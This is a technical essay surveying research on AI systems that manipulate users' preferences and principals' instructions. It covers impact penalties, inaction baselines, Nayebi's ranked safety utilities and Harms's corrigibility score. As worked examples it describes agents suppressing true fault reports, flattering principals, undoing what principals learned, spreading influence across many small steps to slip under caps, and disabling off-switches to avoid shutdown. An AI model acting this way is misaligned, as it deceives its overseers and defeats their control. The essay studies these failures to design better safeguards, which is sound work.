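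The size of these effects depends on the simulation, which its designers set up so that changing users' preferences would increase the recommender's reward. There is less evidence from live systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a reinforcement-learning recommender on YouTube in which one component raised watch time by 0.85%. The study behind that figure did not determine whether any of the gain came from shaping what users wanted later.

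### Errors in the learned model

The table relies on the true dynamics of the simulated users, which a real company would not know. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders entirely on the learned model and tested them on the true users. The penalty still reduced the distance from the natural shift, from 8.23 to 1.05, but it also lowered engagement from 6.40 to 5.48.

The learned model was less successful as a measuring tool. It estimated the distance from the natural shift at 3.53 for the unpenalised reinforcement-learning policy in the table, when the true figure was 8.58, and at 1.54 instead of 0.71 for the penalised policy. It therefore understated the strongest influence and overstated the weakest. This may be because half of the training histories came from a recommender that showed the random slate 80% of the time, so the model had seen much behaviour close to the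 baseline and little like that of an aggressive policy.

Despite these errors, the model still ranked penalised policies above unpenalised ones, although it reversed the order of the two penalised policies, whose true scores were close. A ranking is enough for choosing between recommenders, but a cap requires accurate absolute values. If the limit on distance from the natural shift had been 4, a designer who trusted the model would have approved a policy whose true distance was more than twice that.

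Learned models of users can also be used to increase engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender against such a model, and the trained system earned the highest reward over ten simulated turns. That reward was calculated by the same model, so the result is weak evidence about real users. The paper describes the model as a useful proxy, not an oracle.

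### Harmless shifts at the same price

Carroll and colleagues admit that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so their method will penalise some harmless policies. For example, suppose a music service can keep playing a listener pop songs, which are worth 0.5 to them by any of the three sets of preferences. It could instead introduce them to jazz, which they would come to value at 0.9, though it is worth only 0.1 by their initial preferences and 0.2 by their natural ones. On engagement alone, jazz scores higher, by 0.9 to 0.5. With the three terms equally weighted, pop scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.2, so the service would not introduce the listener to jazz.

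If the new content were extremist videos instead of jazz, all these numbers could be the same. The penalty would then protect the user for the same reason that it deprived the listener of jazz. Adjusting the weights cannot fix this, because any weights that allow the jazz also allow the videos. Adding "learning to like jazz" to the safe list would work, but only if the designer thought of it beforehand.

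The penalty can also be too small. If random slates would have made a user anxious, that anxiety counts as natural, and a recommender that exploits it is penalised only a little.

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls the reasoning behind the penalty promising but the execution lacking. Some users welcome the changes a recommender causes in their preferences, and the paper argues that the only way to separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones is to learn users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. For example, a listener's hope of becoming a jazz fan would justify recommending jazz. But a designer would have to measure meta-preferences as well, and a recommender might influence those too.

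### Whose preferences judge the change

Either applying the penalty or criticising it requires choosing which version of the user judges whether a change was good. Carroll and colleagues examine this choice in the 2024 paper. They describe a person by a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can have different values in different states, and an AI's objective must specify which state's reward function to use.

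Judging a system by the preferences users end up with places no real limit on it, because it can change those preferences so that users approve of what it did. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings is close to this, because people rate a response after it has affected them. A model can then raise its score by flattering people or hiding information from them.

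Judging a recommender by users' initial preferences can lock people into those preferences, even though it seems safer. If Bob, the man in the paper's conspiracy example, already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep recommending conspiracy content and pull him back if he drifts away. Retraining may not help, because Bob will report the same preferences again.

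Using a person's initial preferences as the standard can also favour changing that person. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry, where his new self rates every step at −10, and will keep him there. Judging by his natural preferences leads to the same result, because without the assistant he would have kept both his ambition and his old life. The distance D from the 2022 paper would be negative, since Derek now rates his life as a poet far lower than he would under his natural preferences, so subtracting D would reward the assistant for making him miserable.

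*HorizonBench* (2026) tests how well assistants track changing preferences. In its synthetic conversations, life events change what a user wants, and a model is correct only if it favours the response that suits the user's current preferences rather than their earlier ones. This is reasonable when a new job or a bereavement caused the change, but would be much less so if the assistant had caused it.

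Carroll and colleagues argue that the formal model of a case may not contain enough information to determine which self to trust. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and would want it again. Many people would call the nudge helpful and Bob's conversion wrong, yet the two cases have the same states, actions, rewards and transitions. Any measure computed from that structure, including any distance from a baseline, must therefore give both cases the same score.

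Two of the objectives in the paper restrict influence directly. One requires preferences to follow exactly the course they would have taken had the system done nothing. This amounts to a cap of zero, and in most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction. The other puts no limit on the amount of influence. It accepts a policy π if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every state θ the person could reach,

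where EU_θ is expected utility as judged by θ. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some selves without making it worse for others. Taylor, who cannot choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, shows what this allows. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may persuade Taylor either way.

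This rule generalises the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which requires the person to judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. Approval afterwards is not enough, because a manipulative nudge can create that approval. The rule's drawback is that it makes the system cautious. The system must leave both Bob and Diana alone, because Bob's two selves disagree, as do Diana's. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept such caution or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable.

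### From content to instructions

The same problem can arise when a principal gives an agent instructions. In another of the 2024 examples, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and some time later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If the assistant soothed her worries about her health in the meantime, it partly caused the second instruction. A model like the one from 2022 could in principle estimate how much the assistant influenced her, but it would not settle which instruction the assistant should follow.

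Forecasting is the method that carries over best to an agent's instructions. A designer could predict the instructions that would follow from each of several candidate agents and compare them with a reference course. Even a rough model might identify the agent with the most influence. Anyone can read instructions, which makes them easier to observe than tastes. Carroll and colleagues mention the similar option of measuring users' behaviour directly, which needs no choice model but doesn't show the preferences behind the behaviour.

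An agent would have much less data about its principal than the simulated recommender had about its users. The recommender could learn from 10,000 histories and assume that people with the same internal state change in the same way. A principal is one person or one board, and may give only a handful of instructions during a project. Pooling data from many principals would help, but averages can hide influence aimed at a few people, as in Williams and Carroll's experiment. If a system moved 2% of its users by a distance of 8.58 and left the rest alone, the average shift would be 0.17, well below the penalised recommender's 0.71.

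Instructions also depend on facts more directly than tastes do, so they can change when only the principal's beliefs have changed. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in a person's beliefs should generally not count as a change in their reward function, but they note that current methods of learning rewards conflate the two. A penalty built on such a method would punish the agent for informing its principal.

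The random baseline does not transfer to an agent's reports. A random slate of videos is at worst dull, but random reports from an agent would misinform its principal, so the resulting instructions should not be treated as safe.

A recommender can often do its job without changing anyone's tastes, but an agent that reports faults has to change instructions. Penalising the size of the change would have the same flaw as capping it, because the penalty would fall more heavily on a true fault report than on a flattering message. It would be better to require that the principal would approve of the agent's behaviour from different states of mind. A principal who wants sound work would prefer an agent that reports faults, both before and after hearing about this one, and would reject the flattery once they knew what it concealed. However, applying this test means predicting the principal's judgement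 in states of mind they may never be in, and records of past instructions contain no examples of those.

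## Impact penalties: which counterfactual to compare against

Much of what researchers know about baselines comes from work on side effects. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but no designer can list every object the robot should leave alone. An impact penalty avoids the need for a list by charging the agent for changing its surroundings at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent this reward at each step:

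r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}).

Here r is the task reward for action a_t in state s_t, s_{t+1} is the state that follows, and s′_{t+1} is the baseline state. The deviation measure d gives the distance between the last two states, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They preferred a penalty to a constraint because some tasks need irreversible changes. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, so a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid it however large the reward.

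Their paper treats the baseline and the deviation measure as separate choices, because each causes a different kind of bad behaviour. For an agent that takes instructions, the penalty should protect the instruction source, which means the principal's beliefs, values and circumstances. To compare baselines in this setting, let d be the total variation distance between the probability distributions over the next instruction in the two states. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a reason to compare probabilities instead of single histories. In a chaotic environment, any action leads to a different history from inaction, so a penalty on single histories would punish everything the agent does.

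### Comparing with the start

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It works well if the agent is the only source of change. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as fast without touching the dish. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as damage under this baseline. Agents penalized with either of the paper's two better deviation measures took the sushi off the belt, while an agent with no penalty mostly left it alone.

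Suppose a principal would say "continue" with probability 0.6 today, but tomorrow's budget statement will lower this to 0.2. If the agent stays silent, the distance from the starting probability is 0.4. If it hides the statement or soothes the principal, the distance is 0. A penalty on this distance therefore gives the agent a reason to prevent a change of mind that it did not cause. A cap of 0.1 is worse, because the agent would break it by staying silent and so must interfere.

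### Comparing with an agent that never acted

A second baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The budget statement then affects both the actual state and the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it.

"Doing nothing" can have two meanings here. Krakovna and colleagues have the agent choose an empty action at every step, while an older proposal imagines that nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that these differ, because an agent's mere presence can influence its environment. The difference could be large when the agent works for a principal. Someone who employs an agent to look for faults may take its silence as good news, but might inspect the work personally if they had no agent.

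Either version can lead the agent to undo its own good work, which this literature calls offsetting. In another of the simulations, the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under most of the measures tested, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The measure that reliably avoided this counted only irreversible losses. The agent could always return the vase to the belt, so there was no penalty to offset. That measure would rarely help with influence on a principal, because a principal cannot easily unlearn a fact.

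An agent offsets its effect on future instructions by undoing what the principal has learned. Suppose the agent earns a reward for filing a true fault report, which shifts the next instruction by 0.5 from the baseline. At each of ten steps, it receives a penalty equal to the instruction's distance from the baseline. If the principal stays informed, the penalties total 5. If the agent convinces the principal one step later that the report was a false alarm, they total 0.5 and the agent keeps the reward.

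Some offsetting is desirable, though. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it behind itself. Similarly, an agent that has given its principal a misleading summary should correct it. Krakovna suggests keeping this baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, such as every step at which the vase is intact. For a fault report, this would mean rewarding the agent for as long as the principal knows about the fault.

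Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks also have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that still earns rewards after finishing has a reason to resist shutdown. They call offsetting an unsolved problem, and suggest using a causal graph to identify the effects of completing the task and forbidding the agent to undo those effects but no others. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that reversing an old change can do severe harm if people have since made decisions based on it. A principal who has already hired a repair crew because of the report has made such a decision.

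### Comparing with silence at the latest step

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a baseline that removes the incentive to offset. It compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken the same earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step. The agent receives a penalty for each effect only once, when it causes the effect, and the penalty for inaction is always zero. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this stepwise baseline for the same two reasons.

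In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tower, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The usual fix is an inaction rollout. A simulator starts from the state after the agent's action and from the state that would have followed if it had done nothing, has the agent do nothing from then on in each, and compares what happens later.

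Even with rollouts, the agent's earlier influence becomes part of the baseline for later actions. Vika describes a car that accelerates towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The agent receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not the collision happens. After that, doing nothing means running the light, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, and braking probably does.

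An agent can use this to move its principal a long way under a small cap. Suppose the cap is 5 percentage points per step, and the principal would at first say "continue" with probability 0.4. The agent sends ten messages, each of which raises the probability by 0.05 compared with staying silent at that point. Every message is within the cap, but the probability ends at 0.9. The total shift is 50 points, the same as for the true fault report, which the cap would forbid because it arrives in one message. The cap would also forbid a single honest correction that returned the probability to 0.4.

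The same thing happens with other stepwise limits. *G-CARB* (2026) studied language-model agents doing ordinary tasks with tools whose output may contain hostile instructions. Under a limit on the rate of harmful steps, the measured rate stayed within budget, but the average harm per episode exceeded it. The rate is the number of harmful events divided by the number of steps, so a long episode makes it look small. The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that flattery and manipulation may accumulate in a similar way over everyday use of chatbots, but it presents this as a mechanism to investigate, not a measured effect.

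*CASEL* (2026) describes a ledger that adds up the estimated harm of each action an agent carries out directly and blocks any action that would take the total over a budget. It proves that expected total harm stays within the budget if no action's estimate is below its true expected harm. Calibration does not guarantee this, because calibrated estimates can be right on average but too low for particular actions. Setting a limit when the estimates contain such errors is a separate problem.

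The ledger carries over to influence. Let P_k be the distribution of the final instruction if the agent follows its policy for k steps and then falls silent. Over T steps,

TV(P_T, P_0) ≤ TV(P_1, P_0) + TV(P_2, P_1) + … + TV(P_T, P_{T−1}).

The left side is the agent's influence over the whole episode. Each term on the right is the influence of one step, measured with an inaction rollout that runs to the final instruction. Limiting the sum therefore limits the agent's influence over the episode. A total budget of 0.1 would stop the ten-message campaign after two messages. The ledger has to use total variation because a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences from a moving baseline can understate the total influence.

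The disadvantage is that a ledger counts movement in both directions. If the agent raises the probability by 0.05 and then corrects itself, it has used 0.1 of its budget for no net change and may have too little left to report a fault.

### When silence is not neutral

All inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have ruined the car anyway. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for such continuous tasks an open problem. Doing nothing is also unsafe when a principal depends on an agent for warnings, because faulty work goes ahead if the agent stays silent.

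One alternative is to compare the agent with a simpler, sensible policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a proposal by Kosoy that uses the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to the human as its reference point. In a comment under Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen.

For the fault example, the simpler policy could be to report every fault in plain, standard wording. The principal would then say "continue" with probability 0.1. Against this baseline, the true report scores 0, silence scores 0.5, and the flattering message that makes "continue" certain scores 0.9. With silence as the baseline, the same three options scored 0.5, 0 and 0.4. Changing only the baseline therefore removes the penalty for honesty and penalizes concealment instead. But the designer must specify in advance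 what a plain report contains, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that a better default than inaction is hard to define for tasks in general. An inactive baseline raises further difficulties when applied to the principal's values instead of their next instruction.

### Measuring lost options

The deviation measures in this literature do not compare instructions. They ask what the agent could still achieve. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

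R(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ, a number of at most 1, discounts slow routes. The obvious penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, 1 − R(s; s′). It has its maximum value after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

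d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. In one test, the agent had to move a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one left it movable. The simple penalty failed under every baseline because both routes were irreversible. Relative reachability made the agent take the longer route, since a box in a corner rules out more states.

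Turner and colleagues generalised this to attainable utility preservation, which replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the empty action. The penalty and the agent's new reward are

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅).

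The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent a side effect that the reward did not account for. The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve these goals, because evading shutdown makes an agent more able to achieve almost any goal.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" compares versions of the penalty in small grid worlds. "Correction" tests whether the agent leaves its off-switch working, "Offset" whether it leaves a vase safe after rescuing it, and "Interference" whether it avoids blocking a pallet that is moving toward a person.

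| Version of the penalty | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise baseline, counting only losses | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Whole-episode inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Without rollouts, a one-step comparison can badly underestimate an agent's control over shutdown. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with future steps discounted by 0.996. Disabling the off-switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is 250. A message that prevents a stop order could receive an equally small penalty if the agent would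 have another chance to prevent the order later.

Attainable utility preservation does not favour the true fault report either. With a single auxiliary goal worth 1 if the principal says "continue" and 0 otherwise, the attainable value is 0.6 after silence, 0.1 after the report and 1 after flattery. The penalties before scaling are therefore 0.5 for the report and 0.4 for flattery, the same as with total variation. Flattery would go unpenalised if only losses counted, and counting only gains would spare the report but also a false alarm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the absolute value, on the grounds that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

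Both measures also miss changes that do not affect the agent. Turner remarked under Vika's post that a vase on the other side of the planet would never show up in such a calculation. A change in the principal's values would not show up either if it did not change the agent's own prospects.

### Strict priorities instead of a price

Each of these penalties lets the agent buy influence with enough task reward. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes that possibility by ranking five separate utilities, called heads. The setting is a game in which an assistant and a human each see only part of the situation. The assistant sends a message and then acts without permission, waits for the human's answer, or shuts itself down. If it waits, the human replies ON or OFF. From highest to lowest priority, the heads are:

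1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or shutting down unasked.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the chance that the off-switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every sentence in the message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty between 0 and 1 for the average change in a set of auxiliary utilities. This adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in.
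5. Task: ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five heads, with weights far enough apart that gains on lower heads cannot make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if B is 1 and the smallest possible impact is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. The smallest impact then lowers the sum by 2.1, while the task can add at most 2. A lie lowers the sum by 44, and impact and task together can add at most 23.

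In the first theorem, Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal assistant waits, leaves the switch alone, tells no lies, has zero measured impact, and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof assumes that some truthful message with zero impact is always available. Guaranteeing human benefit also requires the vigilance and caution conditions from Carey and Everitt. Without a vigilant human, a fully corrigible assistant can do harm, as in Nayebi's example of an overseer who always replies ON to a harmful action.

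A second theorem allows for errors in the agent's learned model and its planning. The chance of a safety failure is at most C(ε_plan + 4ε_model), where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 11, so guaranteeing a failure rate below 1% requires a combined error under 0.001, even though the weights sum to 101. Wider gaps reduce C but amplify errors in the upper heads.

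The third theorem extends this to many rounds, but only under severe conditions. Each safety margin must exceed everything the agent could gain later. Nayebi says that larger weights alone can achieve this only if the agent values each round at less than a third of the one before, or an even smaller fraction in some cases, and that designers must otherwise clip rewards. The actual limit is below a tenth, because the possible later gains include all four safety weights, and the top three must each exceed the low-impact weight. By comparison, Turner and colleagues' agents used a discount factor of 0.996.

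The theorem also covers gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If no other failure occurs, the probability that this measure passes λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and T = 10, this upper bound is 98.8%, so it guarantees almost nothing.

Nayebi changed the baseline between versions. In the 2025 version, doing nothing left the world exactly as it was, so the low-impact head compared the outcome with the present state. Turner had warned in a comment on Vika's post that this kind of baseline gives an agent strong incentives to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is on now, and could stay on, would count being switched off as a large change. The 2026 version uses stepwise inaction, in which the human keeps acting and the environment keeps changing while the agent does nothing.

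The 2026 version also suggests an auxiliary utility meant to penalise any change in the chance that someone presses OFF. But the formula takes the maximum over everything the environment might do, so its value stays at 1 as long as someone could press the switch, even if the agent has persuaded them not to. To detect persuasion, the formula would have to use the principal's actual likelihood of pressing.

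With that correction, and no other auxiliary utility, the low-impact head would lead the agent to suppress the true fault report. The report changes the chance of "stop" by 0.5, which incurs a penalty of 10.5 at a weight of 21, while the task head can add a reward of at most 2. Silence incurs no penalty and counts as truthful, since Nayebi's proof allows the assistant to replace a lie with an empty message. Uncertainty gives the agent another reason to stay silent. A sentence with a 5% chance of being false has an expected penalty of 2.2, which also exceeds the task head's maximum reward, although the agent can avoid this by reporting only what it observed.

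For cases where the smallest impact is tiny, Nayebi offers a variant with a free allowance, τ:

low-impact head = −max(0, impact − τ).

This puts a graded budget inside the strict order. Like a plain cap of 0.5, a τ of 0.5 allows both the fault report and the flattering message, but the truthfulness head rejects the message if it contains a false sentence. The advantage of a strict order is that an agent cannot trade unused influence for a lie or a disabled switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues similarly for ranked moral requirements, using the example of a robot that must not kill anyone on its way to fetch coffee. It acknowledges that such rankings are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes are uncertain.

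Flattery made only of true statements would still pass. Nayebi relies on the low-impact head to block statements that are true but misleading, but an allowance large enough to permit the fault report would also permit them. Among the messages that remain, the agent picks the one whose predicted effect on the human's reply gives the highest task utility. This is harmless only if the task utility matches what the human wants. The allowance also applies to each step separately, so with τ at 0.05 the ten-message campaign would incur no penalty.

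A designer could instead add a duty to disclose known faults and rank it above low impact. The agent would then have to report a fault however much the report changed its next instruction, and the allowance could be small. The designer would still have to decide which faults the duty covers.

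## Harms's corrigibility score and instructions that carry an approved degree of influence

Impact penalties compare either the principal's next instruction or what the agent itself could still achieve. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed comparing the principal's values instead. The proposal is part of a plan called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), under which developers would build an AI with no goal except corrigibility. Harms gives a policy π the score

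corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

V stands for the principal's values, and P(V | π) is the probability distribution over those values if the AI follows policy π. Under the null policy, π₀, the AI does nothing. The function sim measures how similar P(V | π) is to P(V | π₀), from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they do not overlap. A policy scores well if it makes the principal more powerful and keeps their values close to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing.

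A review, *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), summarises the formula as empowerment times low impact. "Impact" here is narrower than in side-effect penalties, because the similarity factor covers only the principal's values, not side effects such as broken vases.

### How the formula measures power

In Harms's account, a person has power over some part of the world when their values shape it through their actions. The formula is

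power = E[v(d(v′, a_v))] − E[v(d(v′, a_v′))].

Here v and v′ are value functions, which assign a number to every outcome, and both are drawn at random from a fixed distribution Q. The action a_v is one that someone with values v would take, and d(v′, a) is the outcome when a person whose real values are v′ takes action a. The formula scores both outcomes with v, so it measures how much better things go, by the standard of v, when the person acts on v than when they act on unrelated values.

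Harms's example is a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her meals. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If the servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each other dish 15% of the time, her meal has an expected value of 44.5. If she ordered according to randomly chosen values instead, every dish would be equally likely and the expected value would be 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31. If the servants always brought what she ordered, her power would be about 57.

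Now suppose the servants read her face and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders. She eats better than before, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference. Harms wanted this result, so the person's real values are v′ in both terms. Anything the servants do by reading her values cancels out, leaving only the effect of her order.

Q is fixed in advance and favours simple value functions. If Q were instead the distribution of values the principal is likely to hold, an AI could increase the principal's power by changing that distribution, for instance by making the principal's values more random.

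Empowerment is the principal's expected power under π minus their expected power under the null policy. An AI that maximised empowerment alone would have no objection to brainwashing, because the power formula does not use the principal's actual values. Harms therefore added the similarity factor. The same two ingredients give a measure of manipulation:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

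Manipulation is zero if the AI neither disempowers the principal nor changes their values. If the principal loses no power but the similarity of their values falls to 0.8, manipulation is 0.25. If their values stay the same but their power falls by 1, manipulation is 1, so even cutting someone's telephone line could count as manipulation.

### The fault report under this score

Harms's score rates the true fault report much better than the earlier measures did. Suppose Q contains two equally likely sets of values, one under which sound work matters most and one under which speed does. Given the fault, the first assigns +1 to stopping and −1 to continuing, and the second does the reverse. If the agent stays silent, the principal does not know about the fault and says "continue" with probability 0.6 whichever values they hold. Their power is then zero because their instruction does not depend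 on their values.

Suppose that after the true report, a principal who cares most about soundness says "stop" with probability 0.9, and one who cares most about speed says "continue" with probability 0.9. Power rises to 0.8. The flattering message makes both say "continue" with certainty, so power stays at zero. None of these options changes the principal's values, so the report scores 0.8 while silence and flattery score 0. Total variation, with silence as the baseline, had ranked the report worst because it was the most influential of the three.

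One commenter asked Harms why the AI would not manipulate the principal's actions without changing their values, for example by persuading Alice to always order pizza, which is easy to supply. Harms replied that if Alice orders pizza whatever her values are, the two terms of the power formula are equal and her power is zero. Flattery fails in the fault example for the same reason.

Harms also suspected, but did not prove, that weaker pressure on the principal's actions would always reduce their power. The fault example is a counterexample. If the agent slants its report so that each kind of principal's probability of saying "continue" rises by 0.1, the one who values soundness says "stop" with probability 0.8, and the one who values speed always says "continue". Power is still 0.8, because the gap between the two has not changed. An agent that wanted only a high corrigibility score would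 have no reason to add the slant, but the score would not discourage an agent that also had a reason to prefer "continue".

### The price of changing someone's values

For a simple shutdown problem, Harms first sketched a scoring rule that would subtract 200 points for manipulation. But almost any action has a tiny chance of changing a person's values, so an agent under that rule might always lose all 200 points. The similarity factor makes the deduction gradual. Harms multiplied the two factors instead of adding them because there was no obvious exchange rate between empowerment and a change of values.

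The product still sets an exchange rate. Let similarity be one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions of values. If one policy leaves values alone and another shifts them by 0.2, their scores are

E₁ × 1 and E₂ × 0.8,

where E₁ and E₂ are the empowerment each provides. The second policy wins whenever E₂ is more than 1.25 times E₁. A shift of 0.5 needs twice the empowerment, and a shift of 0.9 needs ten times as much. Only a complete replacement of the principal's values, with no overlap at all, is beyond any price, and Harms rules that case out by assuming that every set of values always keeps some probability. The factor is therefore an influence penalty and not a cap.

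Harms's score has one advantage over the fixed penalty that Ramirez and colleagues criticised, where doubling the stakes was enough to make steering worthwhile. Doubling the empowerment that every policy provides doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. The AI has to find a proportionally better policy, which a very capable AI may be able to do.

The empowerment needed to justify a shift in people's values also depends on the similarity function. Harms's example is exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the values under π from those under the null policy. Suppose there are two possible sets of values and the AI raises the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.7. The total variation is 0.2, and with D in natural logarithms the AI needs 1.09 times the empowerment to justify the shift. If it raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.21, the total variation is the same,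 but the required ratio is 1.59. This function requires more empowerment to justify giving people values they would almost never have held, which seems closer to what most people mean by brainwashing.

Multiplying the factors also gives bad results when one is negative. If a policy lowers the principal's power by 10 and leaves their values unchanged, it scores −10. If it also shifts their values by 0.2, it scores −8, which is better. A perfect optimiser would avoid both policies, since the null policy scores zero. A system still in training might not have learned to do nothing, and a reward based on this score would then favour changing the principal's values whenever the system was lowering their power.

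### Teaching, protecting and unlearning

When proposing the similarity factor, Harms pointed out its most obvious defect. A conversation about the history of philosophy can change a person's values in ways they would welcome on reflection, but the factor penalises these changes as much as any others. A conversation that shifts the principal's values by 0.2 loses a fifth of its score.

The penalty may also give the AI a reason to reverse what it has taught, because restoring the principal's earlier values would bring similarity back to 1. Harms acknowledged that the AI might brainwash the principal into unlearning anything that its own actions had led them to value. This is the offsetting problem from impact penalties, except that here the agent would be undoing a person's considered opinion.

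A commenter raised a third difficulty, that the AI could not protect its principal from other manipulators. Suppose a cult would convert the principal with probability 0.7 if the AI did nothing and 0.1 if the AI helped the principal resist. The cult's likely success is part of the null-policy baseline, so protection counts as a shift of 0.6 and similarity falls to 0.4. Protecting the principal would then have to bring 2.5 times as much empowerment as standing aside to score as well, even if the principal asked for protection.

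Harms agreed and said the problem was worse than the commenter had described. The AI could not even let the principal use a general tool, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate the principal on behalf of the people who would have done so if the AI were absent.

The null policy is a worse baseline over long periods. If an AI did nothing, its owners would presumably switch it off and build another. If that successor would have changed the owners' values, the real AI has a reason to make the same changes, to stay close to the baseline. Harms regarded this as one of several signs that averaging the score over all times was a mistake. Another was that an order given once would bind the AI forever, because the person who gave it would always be one of the principals it had to serve.

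### A baseline in which the agent freezes for a moment

Harms answers the second and third objections by shortening the counterfactual. In this thought experiment, the AI tosses a quantum coin every minute and, with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, does nothing for that minute. Otherwise it behaves normally. The baseline is what the principal's values would be during a minute in which the AI did nothing.

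A person's values barely change in a minute, so this baseline is close to what the principal values now. The AI can build the fortress when asked, because at each moment the principal's values are about the same as they would be if the AI had just frozen. Over a year, those values may differ greatly from what they would have been if the AI had never acted, but the formula no longer includes that comparison. The AI also has much less reason to undo earlier lessons, since their effects are already part of the baseline.

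This applies a stepwise baseline to values, and it has the same weakness as the stepwise baselines for side effects. An AI that shifts values by 0.01 each minute loses only 1% of each minute's score. After fifty minutes the total shift could be 0.5, which the original formula would allow only if empowerment doubled.

How much this matters depends on which period of time the AI cares about. Harms wants it to focus on the present, using its best estimate of the time, so that it serves the principal's current values as expressed in their current actions. An AI that cared only about the present minute would gain nothing from gradual influence. Harms worried that this focus might be too extreme, and suggested spreading the AI's concern over a short window or adding a smoothed penalty for manipulating the principal's past and future selves. Either change would let the AI consider later effects,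 and the smoothed penalty could count some of the gradual influence that the momentary baseline misses.

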